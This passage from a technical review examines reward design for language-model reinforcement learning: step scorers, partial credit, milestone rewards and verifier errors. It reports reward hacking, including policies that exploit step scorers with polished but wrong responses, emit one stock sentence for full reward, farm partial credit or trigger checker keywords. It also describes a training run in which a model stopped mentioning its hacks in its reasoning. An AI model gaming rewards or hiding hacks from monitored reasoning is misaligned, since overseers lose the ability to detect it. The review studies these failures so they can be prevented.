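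Another approach keeps the steps separate and gives each one the sum of its own score and all later scores. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses this sum to credit a step for the reasoning it makes possible. It then subtracts the average over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation, so shifting or rescaling all the sums equally has no effect. But the sum also depends on a step's position. If every response in a group has three steps that score 0.9, the sums are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, and the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training then makes the first step more likely and the last one less likely, although the scorer rated them equally. Kim and Yun report that their training became unstable when they credited tactics with the rewards of later tactics.

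### How policies exploit step scorers

Agrawal and colleagues also tested replacing the answer checker with the step scorer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using the product of the step scores as the only reward. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems, was 31.16%, compared with 71.11% for the same model trained with the checker. In a separate comparison on problems that the model almost never solved, the reward from the step scorer rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The responses looked orderly, with numbered steps and confident wording, but contained basic errors.

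The exploiting policy had adapted to the scorer used in training, since its responses averaged 0.51 on that scorer but only 0.03 on an independent one. Agrawal and colleagues' own method scored 0.20 on the training scorer and 0.14 on the independent one, and got about the same low share of answers right.

The damage depended on the model being trained and on when the step scores applied. A 7-billion-parameter model lost almost nothing, reaching 92.00% with the product and 92.33% with the checker. The small model recovered to 71.00% when the researchers used the product only for groups in which every response was wrong. Their full method, VeriGate, sums the step scores under the same condition, and the small model reached 72.10% with it. Without that condition, the model reached 67.7%, so summing did much less harm than multiplying, though the two versions also differ in whether they credit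 each step separately. Over six benchmarks, VeriGate raised the small model's average from 24.8% to 27.8%, and more than two-thirds of that increase came from one competition benchmark.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, worked out how much of a rising reward was due to style. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with one of two public step scorers as the only reward. The Skywork scorer estimates the chance of success, so they used its last score as the reward. This reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

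They then had a language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The original policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's scored 0.641, and the rephrased versions scored 0.472. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%. Under a larger version of the same scorer, rephrasing lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average. The remaining 57% of the gain does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero. Some of it may come from elaborate but mistaken mathematics that the scorer overrates however it is worded.

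The other scorer, from Alibaba's Qwen family, is meant to detect wrong steps, so Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It received a reward of 1.0 with 0% accuracy. The sentence contains no error, and adding more steps could not raise the lowest score. Agrawal and colleagues had used the same scorer and starting model and also saw exploitation, but with wordier responses.

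In an earlier test, the researchers searched for strings of tokens that would raise this scorer's ratings of flawed solutions, and found none that worked reliably. But resistance to that attack did not predict how the scorer would hold up in training. A more revealing test was to delete the question and leave only the solution, which lowered the Qwen scorer's rating by just 0.07 on average. A scorer that hardly uses the question can find some kinds of error, but it can't tell whether a step helps answer the question.

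Both studies used small policies on problems that the policies could rarely solve, which leaves little reward to gain from real improvement and makes exploiting the scorer more likely. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a milder form of this exploitation in models that solve problems with images. Those policies shifted to cautious analysis and short answers, which left less for the scorer to penalize.

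### Why DeepSeek gave up step scores, and where they have helped

The DeepSeek-R1 paper lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define where one step ends and the next begins in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, DeepSeek's general objections to learned rewards also apply to process reward models, and the paper calls reward hacking inevitable. DeepSeek still found the models good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but concluded that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation. The paper gives no measurements for this comparison.

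Lightman and colleagues' success with ranking solutions did not carry over to training because a policy in training adapts to the scorer. A scorer that ranks finished solutions only has to handle the mistakes an ordinary policy makes. Liu, Xu and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that step scorers often beat outcome scorers at selecting answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

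Some experiments have nevertheless found an advantage in training with step rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small model improved from 33.13% to 63.73% on GSM8K with step rewards alone, and to 53.75% with outcome rewards alone. But the results for mixtures of the two don't follow a smooth trend. A mixture of 10% step rewards and 90% outcome rewards reached only 49.30%, lower than either reward alone, so part of the difference between step and outcome rewards may be variation between runs.

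*ScalePRM* (2025) suggests that a step judge works better when it writes out its checks before giving a verdict. A policy trained with such a judge averaged 41.13% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38% for one trained with the answer key and 34.0% for one trained with a step judge that gave its verdicts directly. Step rewards have also helped outside mathematics, in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), where models learned to analyze data with tools. With outcome rewards alone, the models' responses became less varied and the reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps, but adding step rewards prevented both.

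These results contradict DeepSeek's claim that reward hacking is inevitable, at least over runs of this length. DeepSeek was concerned with the much longer training of large reasoning models, which might still learn to exploit step scores.

### Putting pressure on the written reasoning

A reward that depends on the written steps can change what the model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

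During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start of training.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, and a scorer that looks for mathematical errors may have a weaker effect. But a judge that marks an openly described shortcut as a wrong step creates the same incentive to leave it out, and developers then lose a way to notice it. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models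 write in their reasoning.

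## When credit for partial progress helps and when it stalls learning

Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from when every response in a group is wrong, because it scores some wrong responses higher than others. The score can depend on how many tests a program passes, how many instructions a response follows, or how many intermediate results it reaches. This can let the policy start learning on problems it never solves, but it can also train the policy to produce partial answers instead of complete ones.

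### Graded scores under group normalization

Suppose that four responses to a question are all wrong, and that a grader gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.218, so GRPO computes these advantages:

| Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.35 | +1.61 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 0 | −0.25 | −1.15 |

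The best wrong answer gets +1.61, almost as much as the +1.73 that a correct answer received in the earlier group of eight with two successes. The advantages depend only on how the grades compare with each other. Dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale, so grades of 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0 would produce the same advantages.

A correct answer in the group reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With scores of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the correct answer gets +1.43 and the response that scored 0.6 gets +0.39. Under a reward of 0 or 1, the same two responses would get +1.73 and −0.58, so partial credit encourages the incomplete response instead of penalizing it.

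A very small credit can therefore have a large effect. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification. A verified program earned 1, a program that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. Tan sampled eight responses per task. If one compiles but fails verification and the other seven don't compile, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had passed verification.

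In the five validation tasks whose outputs Tan logged, the policy sometimes drifted toward templates that compiled but failed verification. It still earned full marks on other tasks, since the average validation reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. However, many of the tasks had specifications so weak that a trivial program could satisfy them, so the rise does not cleanly measure programming skill.

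Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it preserves the size of the differences. The best wrong answer in the table would then get +0.35, less than half the +0.75 that a correct answer would get in the group of eight.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning has an older method for rewarding intermediate steps without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999 under the name of potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state, which for a language model is the response written so far. A higher potential marks a more promising state. In the simplest version, each step earns its ordinary reward plus

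bonus = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

and the potential returns to zero when the response ends. Each intermediate potential enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the bonuses for a whole response always add up to −Φ(start). Every response to a question starts from the same state. Shaping therefore shifts all their totals by the same amount, and the policy with the highest average reward remains the best one. Going around in circles doesn't pay either, because returning to an earlier state gives back whatever the policy gained by leaving it.

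The same cancellation means that a failed attempt ends with no partial credit. Suppose the potential starts at 0 and rises by 0.2 at each useful intermediate result. A response that reaches three such results gains 0.6, then loses 0.6 when it ends with a wrong answer. Its total is zero, the same as for a response that reached none of them. If training uses only the totals, a group of wrong answers still provides no signal.

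Shaping can still distribute credit among the steps of a response. The progress rewards in the previous section do this, using the chance of success as the potential. But one failed response can score higher overall than another only if it keeps some of its bonus at the end, and then the guarantee about the best policy no longer holds automatically.

### How a middling answer can hold back a better one

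Even a reward that gives the highest score to the right answer can make the policy slow to find it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed this for a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers to one prompt. The policy has a score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. When the answers have no features in common, training raises the score of an answer at a rate of

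probability of the answer × advantage of the answer

A common answer with a moderate advantage can therefore gain on a rare answer with a larger one.

In one of their simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1, a middling answer has 0.8, and three bad answers have −1 each. The policy starts by choosing the best answer 5% of the time, the middling one 50% and each bad one 15%. The average reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0, so the advantages equal the rewards. The score of the best answer rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the score of the middling answer at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer becomes less likely at first, although it has the highest reward.

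As the middling answer takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the advantage of the best answer shrinks toward 0.2. The policy stalls because the best answer's probability is now so low that its product with the advantage is close to zero. In the simulations, the stall lasted longer when the best answer started at 5% than at 10% or 15%. When the researchers gave the middling answer a reward of −1 as well, the policy moved directly to the best one.

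Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long under three conditions: the middling reward is above the policy's current average but below the maximum, the best answer starts out sufficiently less likely than the middling one, and the answers share no features. If q is the initial probability of the best answer, the time to get close to the maximum reward is at least proportional to q^(−14/13) with the middling reward, but at most proportional to 1/q if the middling answer gets the lowest reward instead. The difference grows without limit as q approaches zero.

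The detailed version of the theorem covers only policies that already give the middling answer close to 90% of the probability or more. The guaranteed ratio between the two times also grows slowly as q shrinks. When q falls by a factor of a million, q^(−1/13) rises by a factor of only 2.9. The actual delay may be much longer than this bound, and stalls also occurred in simulations with less extreme starting points. The proof uses exact averages over all possible answers, but the researchers found the same pattern when they trained on sampled answers.

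The outcome changes if the middling answer resembles the best one. Two answers are similar here when the same change in the parameters makes both more likely. A similarity of 0 means the answers share nothing, and a negative similarity means making one more likely makes the other less likely. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example above.

| Reward for the middling answer | Similarity to the best answer | Initial change in the best answer's probability | Initial change in the middling answer's probability |
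|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.004 | +0.133 |
| −1 | 0 | +0.006 | −0.012 |
| 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.005 | +0.134 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.013 | +0.131 |

When the similarity is 0.5, rewarding the middling answer makes the best answer more likely from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that such a middling answer need not obstruct learning, and that when the two answers are extremely similar, the policy may need the reward for the middling answer to reach the best one. When the similarity is negative, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best answer. A proof that is correct up to its last step probably resembles the complete proof in this sense, but a response that obeys one instruction in a way that makes the other hard to follow does not resemble a response that obeys both.

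Unlike this model, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which helps when the margin between rewards is small. If seven responses score 0.8 and one scores 1, the best response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the others had scored zero. But if the best answer is so rare that all eight responses score 0.8, the group produces no update.

### An experiment with two instructions

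Shang and colleagues tested their prediction on tasks where a response must follow two instructions at once. They took ordinary prompts and added two constraints from IFBench, a benchmark of precise instructions such as starting the response with a verb. All the prompts in a training set had the same two constraints. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO under two rewards. One gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

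When the model initially met one constraint noticeably more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the model initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, produced similar results.

For some pairs of constraints, however, the model learned both quickly with partial credit even though one was much easier at the start. On these pairs, the all-or-nothing reward sometimes worked too, but it sometimes failed completely, especially when the model almost never met both constraints before training. A difference in initial difficulty therefore suggests that partial credit may stall learning, but doesn't guarantee it.

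With only two constraints, the experiment also favors the all-or-nothing reward, because a model has a fair chance of meeting both by luck. On a task with ten subproblems, a model may never solve them all by luck.

### Milestones from a reference solution

Fu and colleagues designed progressive point matching for long tasks of this kind. It gives failed attempts lasting credit while trying to keep the correct answer the best possible outcome. The method needs one reference solution per problem. A language model lists the results established in the solution, usually 6 to 12, as milestones, ending with the final answer. The model also records which milestones make earlier ones redundant.

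During training, the researchers divide each response into segments. In a task with several turns, each turn is a segment. Otherwise, they cut the token limit into four equal parts. A judge reads the response up to the end of each segment and counts the milestones reached so far. The reward for a segment is the increase in that count:

reward for segment k = milestones reached by the end of segment k − milestones reached by the end of segment k − 1

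The judge gives no credit for repeating a milestone it has already counted, or for a true but useless remark that isn't on the list, such as noting that 7 is prime in the earlier remainder problem. Each segment also gets its own advantage, so the policy can learn from the productive first half of a response even if the second half went wrong.

The rule about redundant milestones deals with solutions that take a different route from the reference solution. Suppose the reference has five milestones, the last being the answer. One response reaches the first four and then gives a wrong answer. Another reaches only the first, finds a shortcut, and gives the right answer. A plain count would give the failed response four points and the successful one two. Under the rule, a milestone also counts as reached when the response reaches everything that depends on it. Every milestone leads to the final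 answer, so reaching the answer earns all five points.

This preserves the best policy if some policy always reaches the answer. The segment rewards add up to the number of milestones reached, which is at most n, and a response gets all n only by reaching the answer. The policies with the highest average milestone reward are therefore exactly those that always reach the answer, which are also the best policies under a final-answer reward.

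If no policy always solves a problem, milestone credit can favor one that never does. Suppose that, within the limits of training, one policy solves the problem in half of its attempts and reaches no milestone in the others, averaging 2.5 points out of 5. Another policy never solves it but always reaches four milestones and earns 4 points. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that when the token limit is too low to finish a task, the best behavior under their reward is to make as much partial progress as possible.

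The implementation also departs from the proof. The prompt for building the list of redundant milestones tells the model not to count specific derivations as redundant because of a final answer. On real mathematics problems, a correct solution that takes an unusual route may therefore get less than full marks. In most of their experiments, the researchers add the ordinary final-answer reward to every segment's reward, which gives correct answers an extra advantage.

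### How much signal milestones add

Fu and colleagues compare rewards by their signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average update divided by the typical variation between updates from single responses. The number of samples needed for a reliable update is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio. They assume a task with n milestones. Once the policy has reached everything a milestone depends on, it reaches that milestone with probability p.

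| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio, up to a constant | Samples needed when n rises from 10 to 20, with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | p^(n/2) | 9.3 times as many |
| Share of milestones, one score for the whole response | 1/√n | Twice as many |
| New milestones in each segment, all independent | √n | Half as many |
| New milestones in each segment, each depending on the one before | Constant | The same number |

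When the whole response gets a single score, the update for each segment depends on how well all the other segments went. Scoring the segments separately removes much of this noise, so a longer task with independent parts gives the policy more opportunities to learn from each response. The advantage is smaller when many milestones depend on one difficult early step, because they all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the ratio for segment scores also falls to 1/√n.

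The researchers tested the method on GSM-Infinite, a set of automatically generated word problems of adjustable length. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on problems of three lengths and compared it with models trained on other rewards. Two of these were a process reward from a judge that checked whether each segment was logically correct, and VeriFree, which rewards the probability that the model assigns to a reference solution.

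| Training reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Process reward | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| VeriFree | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Milestones, whole response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Milestones, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, rewarding only the final answer worked slightly better than rewarding each segment for reaching milestones. On the longest problems, rewarding milestones by segment roughly doubled the success rate compared with rewarding only the final answer, while giving milestone credit to the whole response made no difference. At every length, rewarding segments for correctness, which doesn't measure progress, worked worse than rewarding only the final answer.

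The gain at n = 24 depended heavily on how the researchers turned the rewards into updates. When they restored the usual division by the standard deviation, which exaggerates small differences between failed attempts, the success rate fell from 19.1% to 7.1%. This removed nearly all of the benefit and left the rate below the result for the final-answer reward. Removing the final-answer component lowered the rate to 6.3%, close to the starting model's, so milestones alone were not enough on these problems.

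The judge also mattered. To choose its instructions, the researchers gave the policy increasingly long openings of the reference solution and measured how often it went on to solve the problem. A good judge's milestone count should rise with that success rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.856 with the chosen instructions and 0.768 with an ordinary grading prompt.

### Competition problems and early guessing

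The results on real mathematics were less consistent. Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems with known answers and reference solutions, then tested it on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The token limit was about 8,000 in training and twice that in testing.

| Training reward | AIME, first attempt | AIME, any of eight attempts | HMMT, first attempt | HMMT, any of eight attempts |
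|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.0% | 74.0% | 34.6% | 56.9% |
| Final answer | 56.0% | 72.7% | 35.4% | 55.6% |
| VeriFree | 56.9% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 57.8% |
| Milestones | 53.5% | 74.8% | 37.9% | 59.8% |

Milestone credit scored highest on HMMT but trailed the final-answer reward by 2.5 percentage points on first attempts at AIME, a difference of less than one of the exam's 30 problems. On problems from the training set, the first-attempt success rate was 25.8% with milestones and 20.3% with final answers alone, but little of that improvement carried over to the competitions.

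Partial credit had a clearer effect on POPE-hard, a set of problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. The researchers kept the 382 problems that the model could sometimes finish when given the first ten paragraphs of a reference solution. About 95% of the sampled responses were usable for training when milestones earned credit, compared with about 0.2% when only final answers did.

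Training limited the policies to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the evaluation allowed about 16,000. POPE, the strongest competing method, starts half of its training attempts from the opening of a reference solution.

| Training method | Trained at 4,000: first attempt | Trained at 4,000: any of eight | Trained at 8,000: first attempt | Trained at 8,000: any of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.4% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
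| POPE | 1.2% | 6.3% | – | – |
| Milestones, no credit for redundant ones | 2.1% | 9.3% | 4.1% | 11.7% |
| Milestones, full method | 3.5% | 14.8% | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The final-answer reward did not improve the success rate, while rewarding milestones raised it almost tenfold, though only to about 4%. Credit for redundant milestones helped at the shorter limit but made little difference at the longer one. Requiring the policy to reach the milestones in the reference order removed most of the gain, and first-attempt accuracy was only 0.6% with the longer limit.

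Doubling the training limit from 4,000 tokens lowered the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts from 14.8% to 12.5%. Fu and colleagues found that the policy with the longer limit had learned to guess an answer early and stop reasoning. They suggest that it could occasionally finish a problem within the limit, which created pressure to finish quickly. At 4,000 tokens, the policy could not finish a problem, so all of its reward came from intermediate results and it kept reasoning. The same partial credit can therefore encourage either continued reasoning or early guessing, depending on the token limit.

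### Conditions under which partial credit helps

These experiments suggest asking how often the policy already succeeds. An all-or-nothing reward worked on many of the paired instructions because the model sometimes met both before training. On POPE-hard, successes were too rare for it to work. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) found no clear threshold between the two cases in two small experiments. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised the rate at which one model produced a particular film quotation from 3.5% to 99.9% of attempts, but raised the rate at which another model solved one AIME problem from 3.9% to only 10.2%.

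On that AIME problem, partial credit raised the success rate to 92.2%. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A judge checked for five milestones, such as finding how x and y must be related and subtracting the pair (0, 0), which a simple count includes twice. The researchers designed the reward for this one problem and tested the model on it, so the result shows that partial credit can overcome a lack of successes, but not that the model learned a general skill.

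Partial credit also has to reward work that leads toward the full solution. Each milestone on that AIME problem was part of the complete derivation, so learning it made the next one easier to reach. In the experiment with paired instructions, meeting the easier constraint could leave the model no closer to meeting the harder one. This agrees with the theory that a middling answer helps or hinders depending on its similarity to the best answer. For a real task, that similarity is hard to measure in advance. A developer could instead check whether continuations from a partly correct response succeed more often than fresh attempts, as Fu and colleagues do when they calibrate their judge.

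Full success should always earn the most, because otherwise the policy with the highest reward may be one that never finishes. The best answer had the highest reward in every example that Shang and colleagues studied, but the policy could still stall. Clay and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their model to avoid the correct answer to the AIME problem and then applied partial credit. The average reward climbed to about 0.6, but the model never gave the correct answer. The milestones were worth 0.6 in total, so the policy was getting nearly all the credit it could get without solving the problem.

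Clay and colleagues made later milestones worth more to discourage the policy from stopping early. The five milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and a correct answer earned 1. They also report that policies often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps that have earned points before, though they give no measurements of how often this happens. They therefore had their judge subtract 0.3 from any response that used circular reasoning and did not reach the correct answer. The first three milestones were worth 0.20 together and the reward could not fall below zero, so a response that only repeated early steps earned nothing.

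Developers can also change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment by Yiyou Sun and others with a policy that almost never produced a fully correct response. Training with partial credit first, then switching to an all-or-nothing reward, worked better than using that reward from the start. The switch removes partial credit once the policy succeeds often enough to learn without it.

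## The errors of rule-based checkers and model judges, and what they do to training

Many questions have a trusted reference answer, but a correct response may word it differently. It may give an angle in degrees where the reference uses radians, or explain a chemical reaction in other words. Developers can compare the two with a rule-based checker, which mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, or with a model judge, which more often errs by accepting wrong ones. Both kinds of error enter the reward, and the harm they do depends largely on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

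### Correct answers that checkers reject

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Studies of checkers often report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. Recall equals 1 minus the false negative rate.

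Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the precision and recall of three widely used mathematics checkers. They ran the checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and used GPT-4o to decide which responses matched the reference answers. Precision was at least 0.99. Average recall over four datasets ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, so the checkers rejected between 7% and 14% of correct responses. One rejected response gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. On general-science questions, whose answers vary more in form, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. The checkers also rejected more correct responses from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

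*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. This share is larger than the false negative rates above because it is a share of rejected responses rather than of correct ones. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the checker rejects a tenth of those, it rejects 8 correct answers along with the 20 wrong ones, so 29% of its rejections are mistakes. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections in *TinyV* was ordinary language in the response or the reference. Differences in formatting and notation came next, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

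The share of correct answers a checker accepts also depends on its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent answers. The audit also found that one checker accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. When program tests err, they tend to accept incorrect programs, because they cover only some inputs. In another study from the survey, an automated attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

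### Wrong answers that judges accept

A rule-based checker may reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as 12/36 when the reference is 1/3 (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*). A language-model judge can recognize such equivalents but makes other mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues measured both kinds of error on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

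Some learned verifiers make the opposite error and reject many correct responses. The survey also lists AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Model judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer at all. Huang and colleagues took 471 problems and replaced the answers with 13 kinds of junk, including stray punctuation, gibberish and confident-sounding openings. One small mathematics model accepted 77.9% of one kind of junk. Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, accepted 1.2% of the junk on average, and its mathematics-specialized counterpart accepted 12.0%.

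Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite found much higher rates with single symbols and stock opening phrases. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The two results for Qwen2.5-72B differ by a factor of more than fifty, so a low rate on one set of junk answers is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

### How errors scale the learning signal

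Suppose that a verifier gives rewards of 0 and 1, and that its errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Let FP be its false positive rate and FN its false negative rate. A correct response then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FP − FN

which statisticians call Youden's index. It plays the same part here as α − β did in the theorem about sound and flawed reasoning. If a share a of the responses is correct, the mean advantages before division by the standard deviation are:

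correct response: (1 − a) × J

wrong response: −a × J

A perfect verifier has J = 1, so J is the fraction of the signal that survives the errors.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 |
| Judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.588 |

When a quarter of the responses are correct, the MATH-500 judge accepts 46% of all responses, and 55% of those it accepts are wrong. The update still points in the right direction, because correct responses earn the reward more often than wrong ones. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.499, correct responses have an average advantage of +0.76 and wrong ones −0.25. A perfect verifier would give +1.73 and −0.58. So GRPO keeps about 44% of the signal, slightly less than J, because the judge's errors also raise the standard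 deviation. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, keeps exactly the fraction J.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this reasoning to whole training runs. In their model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out and accuracy approaches 100%, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, accuracy doesn't change systematically, and if J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

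Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. After 1,410 updates, the results were:

| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
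| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect, but the runs were too short to show whether training with a noisy verifier eventually catches up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests that prediction on GSM8K with two smaller models. Sampling more responses per question didn't close the gap between noisy and clean rewards.

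The two studies' results also differ on which error is worse. At J = 0.3, false positives harmed Rad and colleagues' model more than false negatives did, while false negatives did more harm on GSM8K. The formula for the rate of change may explain this difference. At an accuracy of 12.8%, J / σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, so the policy should learn more than twice as fast with only false negatives. The order reverses once accuracy passes 50%, and small models can score well above that on GSM8K.

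Noise can also lower the final accuracy when developers penalize distance from a reference model. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Rad and colleagues show that this point is closer to the reference model when J is smaller.

J has not predicted every outcome, even for random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J = 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without the reversals, but a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, random rewards, with J = 0, raised a Qwen mathematics model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still dispute why the Qwen model improved. It may have seen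 the benchmark during pretraining, or the limit on the size of updates may have strengthened habits it already had.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can't learn to exploit a verifier's random errors, because no change in its responses makes them more likely. But real verifiers tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of response. If the mistake is a false positive, the policy can earn more reward by producing that kind of response more often.

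Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors of both types in a checker for decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for up to 500 updates with each kind of error. In the table, a keyword is a word that makes the checker accept any response containing it.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
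| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts the name of a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and rejections based on format mostly delayed learning, although the OLMo model ended well below its clean result when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Errors that the policy could trigger did far more damage. Accuracy in the last row fell almost to zero, although the theory of random errors rules out a collapse in any of the last three rows. The checkers in those rows never reject a correct answer, so their J is 1 − FP and can't fall below zero.

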